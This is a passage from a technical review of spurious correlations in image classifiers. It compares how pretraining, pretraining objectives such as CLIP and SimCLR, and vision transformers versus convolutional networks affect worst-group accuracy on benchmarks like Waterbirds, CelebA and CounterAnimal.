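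For more natural images, the researchers split ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and cartoons) into in-support and out-of-support images. They trained a classifier to tell each dataset from ImageNet and counted an image as out-of-support if it was more than five times as likely to belong to the new dataset. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining increased effective robustness much more on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The out-of-support images were also harder, which leaves more room to improve, but the difference remained after the researchers reweighted the images to match difficulty. Only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 ImageNet-R images were in-support.

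Pretraining again gave little benefit on ImageNet-V2, even on the 8,080 images that the procedure labelled out-of-support. Evidently, pretraining does not always help models classify out-of-support images.

### Sixty-four portraits

If pretraining helps with unfamiliar images but not with bias, a sensible plan is to rely on pretraining to handle unfamiliar images and fine-tune on a small, unbiased dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with hair color in CelebA. They took portraits of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each, changing blond hair to brown or black and the reverse. The model sometimes changed eye color or skin tone too, so they kept only its changes to the hair. Since every face appears once as blond and once as not blond, nothing else about the person predicts the class.

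A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of the edited portraits had high average accuracy and was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The model fine-tuned on CelebA had little effective robustness compared with networks trained from scratch on CelebA. Training from scratch on the edited portraits also produced robust classifiers, but they needed far more images to reach similar accuracy.

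The 64 portraits include no men, although blond men are the worst-performing group in CelebA. The classifier therefore could not learn from them that men are rarely blond. It still had to extrapolate to recognize hair color on men's faces, and the pretrained model did this better than networks trained from scratch on the same portraits. A simpler set of unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also worked well, though the edited pairs worked better.

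Each fine-tuning set has 64 images, but the researchers chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. It also helps to know which attribute to edit, and many core features are harder to isolate than hair is in a portrait.

Fine-tuning remains risky when nobody can collect or edit such a set. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the same problem, which is that gradient updates can't separate the signal that makes the task learnable from a property that merely accompanies it. Its method aims to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on that property without deleting the property from the pretrained model, since the model may need it for the task.

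### How far Waterbirds conflicts with this

In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA with and without ImageNet pretraining.

| Dataset | Pretraining | Average accuracy | Base WGA | DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 88.0% | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Waterbirds | ImageNet | 98.1% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | None | 95.7% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| CelebA | ImageNet | 95.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |

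Pretraining added 68 points of base WGA on Waterbirds, but this is raw WGA, and average accuracy also rose by 10 points. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% here, so the network trained from scratch, at 88.0%, hadn't even learned the shortcut properly. Pretraining made the classifier much better overall, and the worst group benefited along with the rest.

Izmailov and colleagues fitted a line on which each extra point of average accuracy goes with 8.3 more points of base WGA. As a rough check, ten extra points of average accuracy would predict a rise in WGA of about 84 points, more than the actual 68. This does not measure effective robustness, because their pool contained many pretrained models and the true trend is curved, but it does show that WGA can rise greatly without any gain in effective robustness. Similarly, in the invented example, the better backbone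 raises average accuracy from 95% to 99% and WGA from 0% to 99%, but a network trained from scratch that recognized birds equally well would score the same.

Measuring effective robustness properly on Waterbirds would require networks trained from scratch that also average about 98% accuracy, and 4,795 images are probably too few to produce them. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and there pretrained networks and those trained from scratch have almost the same average accuracy. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points even though average accuracy fell slightly, which looks like a little effective robustness. Scores varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, so the true gain could be much smaller.

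The number of counterexamples matters too. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the 240 minority images out of fine-tuning, the pretrained network's base worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.9% to 31.9%, while its average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.0%. Well over half of its lead over the network trained from scratch depended on these images, which made up 5% of the training set. Pretraining seems to have helped largely by letting the network learn more from them.

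Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, had found the same with text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was that sentences with many words in common usually do. Only 727 of about 393,000 training pairs were clear counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second did not follow. On a test made to defeat the shortcut, the language model BERT scored 49.9% (chance level) without pretraining and 62.5% with it. The larger version of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

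Removing the training pairs that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those that had the most words in common, brought most of the pretrained models close to chance as well once 6.4% of the data were gone. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pretraining had not taught the models to avoid relying on shared words in general.

The benefit of pretraining also depended on how hard the exceptions were to learn. In a second task, recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing, the training data had 247 clear exceptions to a similar shortcut. BERT scored 36.1% on the corresponding test with pretraining and 40.6% without it. Recognizing these exceptions requires noticing subtle changes in word order, and Tu and colleagues suggest that models need more examples to learn them.

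Fine-tuning BERT for longer also helped. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on the test built to defeat the shortcut kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping after three passes would have missed much of the improvement. With CLIP, by contrast, light fine-tuning preserved the model's robustness to tints. The difference may be that CLIP already had a working classifier to preserve, while BERT had to learn the exceptions from the new data.

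Cohen-Wang and colleagues see these results as consistent with their rule. If counterexamples are very rare, an in-support shift is close to an out-of-support one, and the model has to extrapolate from the few it has seen. Their own tint experiment supports this. Pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the fine-tuning images had their class's own tint, but almost none at weaker correlations.

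This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test because it sets no threshold in advance for how rare the counterexamples must be. Their share of the class can't fully explain how much pretraining helps. Waterbirds on land are 5.0% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, and blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's, yet pretraining added 68 points of WGA on Waterbirds and only 7 on CelebA. The number of counterexamples differs much more (56 in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA), as does the size of the datasets.

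When the fine-tuning set has a few thousand images, pretraining is likely to substantially improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, and the rule of thumb is no reason to doubt this. When the dataset is large and a shortcut strongly predicts the label, better-balanced data are a safer choice than more pretraining. Combining the two can also work, since they tend to correct different mistakes.

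### Yellow birds and human faces

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds measures reliance on only one spurious feature, the background. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for other spurious features by comparing ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds with and without ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained networks averaged 89.1% accuracy, and those without pretraining averaged 63.9%.

Their method compares which training images pretrained networks and networks without pretraining depend on. They trained many networks of each kind on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each training image affected the result for each test image. Each test image then has two lists of influences, θ₁ for the pretrained networks and θ₂ for the others. Subtracting from θ₁ its projection onto θ₂ leaves the influences specific to the pretrained networks, and the reverse subtraction leaves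 those specific to the others. A principal component analysis of these remaining influences identifies sets of test images that the two kinds of network treat differently. People then look at each set, guess what its images have in common, and add that feature to other images to see if the predictions change.

One set consisted of yellow landbirds. Adding a small yellow square to test images raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12 percentage points in networks trained from scratch but lowered it by 4 points in pretrained networks, so pretraining had removed the reliance on yellow. Another set consisted of landbird pictures with human faces in the background. Pasting a face into the background raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points in pretrained networks and had no significant effect in networks trained from scratch. Both differences grew with larger squares and faces.

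The face effect is small, and the pasted faces came from ImageNet photographs, which could make them easier for an ImageNet backbone to recognize. Still, the experiment shows that the same pretraining can weaken one shortcut and introduce another. A likely reason is that some of the forest backgrounds in Waterbirds include people. A network trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 images can't recognize faces well enough to use them as a cue, but a pretrained one can. If so, the correlation was already in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining supplied the feature needed to use it.

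Pretraining can also introduce a bias. Salman and colleagues showed that biases planted in pretraining carry over to the fine-tuned model. However, Wang and Russakovsky found that fine-tuning on roughly 500 to 4,000 portraits, depending on the attribute, could overwrite a bias from pretraining.

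## Does the pretraining objective matter?

The pretraining objective makes little difference to a fine-tuned classifier's worst-group accuracy (WGA), at least when the network and pretraining images are the same. The objective matters more if a shortcut predicts the pretraining labels perfectly. It may also affect which shortcuts a backbone picks up, such as logos, faces or the type of camera. Image-text models such as CLIP often have low WGA in zero-shot use, but training a suitable head on the same features can correct much of this.

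### What each objective rewards

Supervised pretraining rewards any feature that helps predict the label. If water identified ducks as reliably as their shape did, a network could reach the same loss with either feature and wouldn't need to learn both. Finer labels make a background feature like water less likely to suffice, because a network can't use water to distinguish ducks from geese when both swim on it.

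Contrastive methods such as SimCLR need no labels. They make two altered copies of each image by cropping it, changing its colors and blurring it. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the features of the two copies of image i, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ],

where j runs over the images in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the copies of one image resemble each other more than they resemble copies of other images. A background helps with this, since two crops of a gull photograph may both contain the sea while only one contains the gull. But the network also gains from the gull, because there may be other pictures of the sea in the batch. Barlow Twins compares altered copies too, with a different way of stopping the network from giving every image the same features. In DINO, which uses self-distillation, the network learns to match the output of a slowly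 changing copy of itself that sees a different crop.

Masked reconstruction hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Much of a typical photograph is background, so a network that ignored the background would do badly. Image-text training, as in CLIP, uses the loss above with the features of the image's caption as yᵢ. This encourages the network to use any feature that helps match images to captions, including a beach in the background if most pictures captioned "gull" show one.

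None of these losses distinguishes an object from its background, and most encourage the network to encode both. A classifier head can still ignore the background, so the objective does harm mainly if it leads the backbone to omit the core feature or to encode the spurious one much more strongly.

### One ResNet-50, five starting points

The cleanest comparison comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who kept the architecture and pretraining images the same across objectives. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k with labels, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins.

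Supervised pretraining did best on every dataset, with the label-free methods close behind. Training from random weights did far worse on Waterbirds and the satellite photographs, but only moderately worse on CelebA. Pretraining the network at all therefore mattered more than the choice of objective.

ImageNet's labels include many kinds of birds, which gives supervised pretraining an advantage on Waterbirds, but that can't explain its lead on X-rays. Fine-tuning may also have reduced larger differences in the pretrained features, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the same backbones would compare if their features were frozen.

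Augmentations are harder to separate from the objective because contrastive methods need them to make altered copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues found that augmentations can affect the features even during fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, Random Erasing, which blanks out a block of each image, lowered the WGA measured after the head was retrained with deep feature reweighting (DFR). They suggest that the block can easily cover a whole bird but seldom the whole background, which makes the background a more reliable cue. Aggressive cropping in pretraining could have a similar effect on small objects.

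### When the shortcut always works

ImageNet usually contains some exceptions to its shortcuts. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) trained backbones on biased data with no exceptions. They compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, using the same data and augmentations for each. They then froze each backbone and trained a new head on a small amount of data without the bias, much as DFR does.

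In one experiment, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. In the training images, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit, which is much easier to learn, was enough to predict the label. The test images paired digits and photographs at random. The table shows how often each classifier told cars from planes, averaged over the methods of each type.

| Objective | Head trained on biased pairs | Head trained on random pairs |
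|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoders | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised | 51.3% | 86.1% |

All three backbones do no better than chance when the head is trained on the biased data. Retraining the head shows that the label-free backbones, unlike the supervised one, had learned features of the photograph. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier study of contrastive learning, which did not retrain the head, reached the opposite conclusion.

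The supervised backbone's failure depended on the shortcut being perfect. In a test with colored shapes, where color predicted shape, a new head recognized the shape 82.7% of the time with self-supervised features and 44.0% with supervised ones. Once the training data contained enough exceptions, supervised training did as well as self-supervised training.

Shi and colleagues ran more realistic tests on tissue scans from several hospitals and satellite photographs from several continents, using a DenseNet-121 for every objective. They selected training images so that the hospital or continent predicted the label. The scores below are average accuracy for the tissue scans and WGA for the satellite photographs, both with the new head.

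| Training data | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans, original | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Tissue scans, perfect shortcut | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Satellite photographs, original | 35.6% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| Satellite photographs, perfect shortcut | 25.7% | 26.9% | 18.3% |

The perfect shortcut hurt supervised training most on both datasets. On the satellite photographs, though, it only erased supervised training's lead over self-supervised training, leaving a difference of about one point. The tissue results vary by several points between runs.

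Shi and colleagues also emphasize that the label-free methods lost less accuracy when the data changed. On the original satellite photographs, WGA fell by 37.7 points with supervised training and by 9.1 with self-supervised. But the supervised model started from about 73% and the self-supervised model from about 39%, so the supervised model was still better after the drop. The smaller drop is therefore not a reason to choose the self-supervised backbone.

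The autoencoders are only a rough guide to masked reconstruction, because their input images are not masked. They did well on tissue images but poorly on satellite photographs, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders wasted capacity on fine detail in the photographs. On Spurious ImageNet, the two versions of the EVA-G transformer, one pretrained by masked reconstruction and the other on captioned images, scored almost the same.

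### What zero-shot scores measure

Image-text models look much worse than other backbones in zero-shot use, where the class names serve as the classifier head. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average accuracy and WGA. The table gives results for CLIP's ResNet-50 on four of the benchmarks. An adapter is a small two-layer network that transforms the frozen image features before the model compares them with the class names.

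| Dataset | What separates the groups | Zero-shot average | Zero-shot WGA | Linear probe WGA | Adapter WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2% | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | Gender | 81.9% | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 86.7% | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source of the image | 69.9% | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |

The 80.7-point gap comes from Living-17, whose groups are kinds of animal within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". A model that fails to recognize one kind of ape as an ape has a serious problem, but it isn't necessarily relying on a spurious feature. The gap was 55.6 points on Waterbirds and only 7.9 on CelebA.

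The classification head can greatly change worst-group accuracy (WGA) even when the image features stay the same. On CelebA, replacing CLIP's text head with a linear probe trained with ERM cut WGA from 74.0% to 11.9%. The probe had been fitted to CelebA, where blond men are rare, while the text head had not. On Living-17, where the groups within each class are about the same size, the probe raised WGA by 47 points.

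Zhang and Ré then trained adapters with an additional contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class that start far apart and pushes apart similar images of different classes. They used no group labels for training. Across the nine benchmarks, WGA rose by between 8.5 and 56.0 points over zero-shot use. Because CLIP itself was unchanged, its image features must already have contained much of the information needed to classify the worst groups.

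The CLIP probe's worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds is far below the 60.2% that Darbinyan and colleagues got from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50. The background may dominate CLIP's features more than it does the ResNet's. However, the two studies fitted their probes differently, and Holstege and colleagues changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points just by preparing the features differently.

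In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between head and features with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Its zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds was 59.4% when prompted to identify the bird and 90.6% when prompted to identify the background. Adding an instruction to ignore the background raised the score for birds only to 61.4%. A similar instruction raised WGA on CelebA from 77.7% to 86.7%, so their conclusion that such prompts make no substantial difference fits Waterbirds better than CelebA.

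Across three sizes of CLIP with varying amounts of pretraining data, the zero-shot gap between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds did not shrink with scale. But a linear head trained on the same features to minimize the worst group's loss improved with scale in both average accuracy and WGA, on Waterbirds and CelebA, so scaling had improved the features without narrowing the zero-shot gap.

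One theoretical explanation is that image-text pretraining can give "waterbird" and "water background" almost the same text features if the two usually occur together. The image features also mix bird and background, and give the background more weight. In a simplified model of this process, zero-shot accuracy on minority images, such as waterbirds on land, is worse than guessing even with unlimited pretraining data. A classifier head trained on suitable labelled images can weight the features differently.

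To reduce spurious reliance, Setlur and colleagues used the model to label the background of each training image, then trained a head to minimize the loss on the worst of the resulting groups. The head's worst-group accuracy (WGA) came close to that of Group DRO with human group labels.

A trained head can also make CLIP less robust. In the 89-model comparison in *Spuriosity Rankings*, training a linear head on ImageNet considerably reduced CLIP's effective robustness, with the image encoder unchanged. Zero-shot CLIP avoids some of ImageNet's shortcuts partly because its head isn't trained on ImageNet.

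### Polar bears on grass

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, to test for shortcuts that CLIP itself has learned. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept the animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Each animal has an "easy" group of photographs, with the background on which the model was most accurate, and a "hard" group, with the background on which it was least accurate. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

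Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, usually by a wider margin than ImageNet models. But many CLIP models were also less accurate than ImageNet models on the easy photographs, so the table groups models with similar accuracy on those.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ImageNet labels | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
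| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captioned images | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B captioned images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, filtered captioned images | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered captioned images | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

At similar easy accuracy, the CLIP models range from slightly ahead of the ImageNet models to 4.4 points behind, a much smaller difference than in the raw drops. For example, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does about as well as VGG-11, an old convolutional network, but its drop is 6.5 points larger than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16's.

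Even the remaining difference is hard to attribute to the objective. A CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs to include, so the dataset is biased against CLIP, just as Spurious ImageNet is biased against ImageNet classifiers. The ImageNet models also have heads trained on exactly these classes, while CLIP matches images to class names. In every pair, the models were pretrained on different images. Among the CLIP models, filtering the data helped more than adding to it. For a ViT-B/16, the drop was 20.9 points with LAION-400M, 20.0 with the larger LAION-2B, and 14.4 with the filtered DFN-2B.

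The same study includes a better-controlled test on a dataset with nine object classes, each assigned a background color that appears in 80% of its training images. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each pretrained CLIP model with the image-text loss and another as an ordinary classifier. When the background colors in the test images no longer matched the classes, the image-text loss gave no meaningful advantage, even when the captions mentioned the background color. The comparison uses the same starting networks and fine-tuning data, but it tests the objective during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

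A theorem in the study gives conditions under which image-text training fails. The model has one core feature with strength 1 and variance σ², and one less noisy background feature with strength μ that matches the class in a share p of the training images. On images where the background contradicts the class, the zero-shot error is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the bell-curve function used for effective robustness and

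κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / (a positive number).

If exceptions are very rare (p close to 1) and the background is strong (μ at least (σ² + 2)/2), κ is close to zero or negative, and the model gets about half or more of these images wrong. This shows that captions don't automatically prevent shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often real pretraining data meet these conditions.

The hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animals from their surroundings before classifying them. For two of the stronger CLIP models, the gaps of about 10% and 6% hardly changed, so background alone can't explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

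CLIP's difficulty with backgrounds may also depend on design choices outside the loss. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a ViT-B/16 on the same 12 million captioned images. One started from random weights. The other started from DINO's weights and a pretrained text model, and it summarized the image by taking each feature's maximum over all positions. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical, at 46.0% and 45.3%, but a score for how accurately the model marks out objects rose from 17.5% to 50.8%. They report that the changes also made the model more robust on Waterbirds. Because they changed several things at once, these gains can't be attributed to DINO's weights alone.

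### Logos, captions and faces

Different objectives can also favor different spurious features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for backbones that produce correct results for the wrong reasons. Their method breaks down the similarity between two images' features into contributions from pairs of regions, so it can find a shortcut before anyone trains a classification head.

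CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the similarity came from the trucks. Adding the logo to every test image lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's features from 85.0% to 80.5% on a task with eight kinds of truck.

For pictures of fish, all three backbones responded to the people holding them and hardly at all to the fish. When the test was restricted to pictures with people in them and the classes were rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins, while a supervised baseline was generally more stable. Fish may be harder to identify when someone is holding them, so the difference from the baseline is more informative than the drop alone.

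Kauffmann and colleagues think cropping explains the attention to people, since a person in the middle of a picture is likely to appear in both crops. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures to captions. They conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. This is plausible for the two cropping methods, but CLIP also learned from different images, so its reliance on text could come from either the method or the data.

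The consequences can be serious in medicine. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% balanced accuracy. It correctly classified every image from one source, all of them COVID-negative. On images from the other source, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. PubMedCLIP had treated positive X-rays as similar because of text printed on them.

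*From What to How* reports related weaknesses in CLIP. It identified more than 220 failures, including confusion caused by words with two meanings, such as "crane", and by text in the image. CLIP handled visual shortcuts better than linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous words and text in images much worse.

### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 frozen backbones for traces of how a picture was taken and processed. They compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet pictures by varying amounts and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the features. Image-text models did best, with some scoring above 80% on all three tasks, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. Self-supervised models generally did worst. Supervised models were in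 between, though many ConvNeXts came close to image-text models.

To test for traces of the camera, the researchers masked 95% of each photograph so that its subject provided little information. Random guessing among the nine camera manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Every image-text model still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, which no self-supervised model reached.

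These traces can change a classifier's answers. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the most similar training pictures. They compressed training pictures of the correct class differently from the test picture, and all other training pictures the same way as the test picture. Accuracy fell for the sensitive models, and it rose when they reversed the arrangement. Image-text models were the most affected and self-supervised models the least. When compression was assigned at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal, so the traces do the most harm when they are linked to the classes.

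A second test used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene photographed with a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find its partner among other pictures. One model found nearly all the partners when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera, but fewer than 85% when they came from the given photograph's type. Image-text models again had the largest differences between the two conditions.

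The 47 backbones differ in data, architecture and augmentations as well as objective. Ramos and colleagues suspected the augmentations, because self-supervised methods alter colors and blur images heavily while image-text training usually doesn't. Adding augmentations to an image-text model did reduce the traces.

In more controlled experiments, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how many of the class's images used it. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, a supervised ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression and better at detecting resizing and camera make. Captions can also be linked to camera settings. Football pictures in LAION, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. ResNet-50s trained with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images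 were disrupted most by camera differences when the link between subject and camera settings was strongest. Supervised training and CLIP's loss can therefore both produce this shortcut if the data contain it.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k usually reduces reliance on ImageNet's visible shortcuts, but image class and compression are more strongly linked in it than in ImageNet-1k. Stojnić and colleagues compared four types of network pretrained on each dataset, and the ImageNet-21k versions were consistently more sensitive to compression traces.

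Adding color changes, blurring and conversion to grayscale, which DINOv2 also uses, greatly reduced a supervised ResNet-50's sensitivity to both processing and camera, even with the training objective unchanged. The advantage of self-supervised backbones on these tests may come largely from their augmentations. Stojnić and colleagues also added a linear layer to already trained backbones to make compression harder to detect from the features. This reduced sensitivity in supervised, self-supervised and image-text models.

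## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

The evidence doesn't show that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. On Waterbirds, transformers have usually beaten convolutional networks of similar size after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but have done about as well or worse after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining and fine-tuning recipes often make a bigger difference than the choice of architecture.

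### Neighborhoods and patches

Because a convolutional network builds up from small neighborhoods of pixels, information from opposite corners of a picture meets only after many layers. In a vision transformer (ViT), which might cut the picture into 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on. In each attention layer, patch i receives the sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

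where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from patch j. The attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on what the patches contain, so the network can give large weights to the bird's patches and small ones to the background, wherever the bird is.

Early tests of other kinds of robustness encouraged this idea. Paul and Chen, in *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners*, tested ViTs on corrupted images, distribution shifts and unusually difficult photographs. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues in 2021 compared a transformer with a ResNet-50 of similar size, using the same training recipe for both. The two resisted deliberate attacks equally well, but the transformer did better on distorted and unusual images.

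None of these tests involves a shortcut that works in the training data. There was also reason to expect transformers to do worse on such shortcuts. They have no built-in preference for local patterns, so they have to learn more from the data and may overfit more easily.

### The lead on Waterbirds

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared ViTs with BiT models, which are convolutional networks based on ResNet. They fine-tuned both with ERM on Waterbirds and on a CelebA task in which the class is gray hair and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives WGA by pretraining dataset.

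| Network | Parameters | Waterbirds, 21k | Waterbirds, 1k | Gray hair, 21k | Gray hair, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 89.3% | 44.6% | 94.1% | 88.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 85.5% | 46.7% | 91.5% | 87.1% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 6 million | 71.7% | 41.8% | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 60.3% | 89.8% | 88.3% |
| BiT R101x1 | 43 million | 77.5% | 64.9% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
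| BiT R50x1 | 24 million | 75.1% | 63.5% | 87.7% | 90.9% |

ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 are close in size, but with ImageNet-21k pretraining, the transformer leads by 10 points on Waterbirds and 4 on gray hair. ViT-B/16 also beats the largest BiT, despite having less than half as many parameters. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, however, every BiT beats every transformer on Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust if their pretraining dataset is large enough, and otherwise more prone to overfit to the spurious feature.

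However, the two families were fine-tuned differently. The ViTs trained at a learning rate of 0.03 for 1,000 or 2,000 steps, and the BiT models trained at 0.003 for 500 steps, which is about 53 passes through Waterbirds. With ViT-S/16, average accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes, but accuracy on the minority images kept rising until about the 50th. The BiT models may have needed more than 53 passes at their lower learning rate.

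Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background and counted how often a network that had classified one version correctly gave the same answer for the other. ViT-B/16 did so for 93.9% of the pairs and BiT R50x3 for 92.9%, a much smaller gap than the 9 points in WGA. Part of the WGA gap may therefore come from birds that BiT tends to misclassify on any background. One weakness of the test is that it probably includes birds from the training set, since it uses 11,788 pairs, as many as there are photographs in the bird collection behind Waterbirds.

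Transformers had a much clearer lead on pictures of land or water with no bird in them. A good classifier should be less confident about these than about pictures of birds. The AUC for telling the two apart by confidence was 0.91 for ViT-B/16 and 0.59 for BiT R50x3. In the equivalent test for gray hair, which used pictures of bald men, the AUCs were closer, at 0.88 and 0.85.

### Newer convolutional networks

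In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. Its base worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds was 88.9%, almost the same as ViT-B/16's. Across their 78 models, they saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers, although their training recipe worked poorly for some of the transformers. A network therefore doesn't need attention to reach this score. But ConvNeXt Large has about 200 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViT-B/16, so the result doesn't show that the two families perform equally well at the same size.

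The journal version of the transformer study, Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, no longer states in its abstract that transformers beat convolutional networks. It emphasizes larger models and more pretraining data instead. It also adds several newer networks, with these results on Waterbirds:

| Network | Type | Parameters | WGA, 21k | WGA, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
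| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 million | 87.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT III-B | Transformer | 86 million | 82.5% | 69.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 million | 76.7% | 66.1% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 28 million | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| DeiT III-S | Transformer | 22 million | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 28 million | 69.6% | 63.2% |

After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the transformers are still 6 to 11 points ahead of the ConvNeXt of similar size, which is the best evidence in their favor. But on Spurious ImageNet, ViT-B and the ConvNeXts score about the same after this pretraining.

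With ImageNet-1k pretraining, ConvNeXt falls between the two transformers at both sizes. The DeiT III results also weaken the claim that transformers do badly after pretraining on a small dataset. The ImageNet-1k transformers in the 2022 comparison were DeiTs, which have the same architecture as the ViTs but a different pretraining recipe. DeiT III, a later recipe for nearly the same architecture, raised the base-sized model's WGA from 44.6% to 69.6% on the same ImageNet-1k images. A large part of the original shortfall therefore probably came from the recipe.

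### Does attention explain the lead?

Ghosal and colleagues traced which patches the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 relied on by multiplying the attention weights of all its layers. In their example pictures, patches throughout the image attended most to a few showing the bird's beak, claws or plumage, even for a waterbird on land. In the journal version, the much less robust ViT-Ti/16 attended mostly to the background in minority images.

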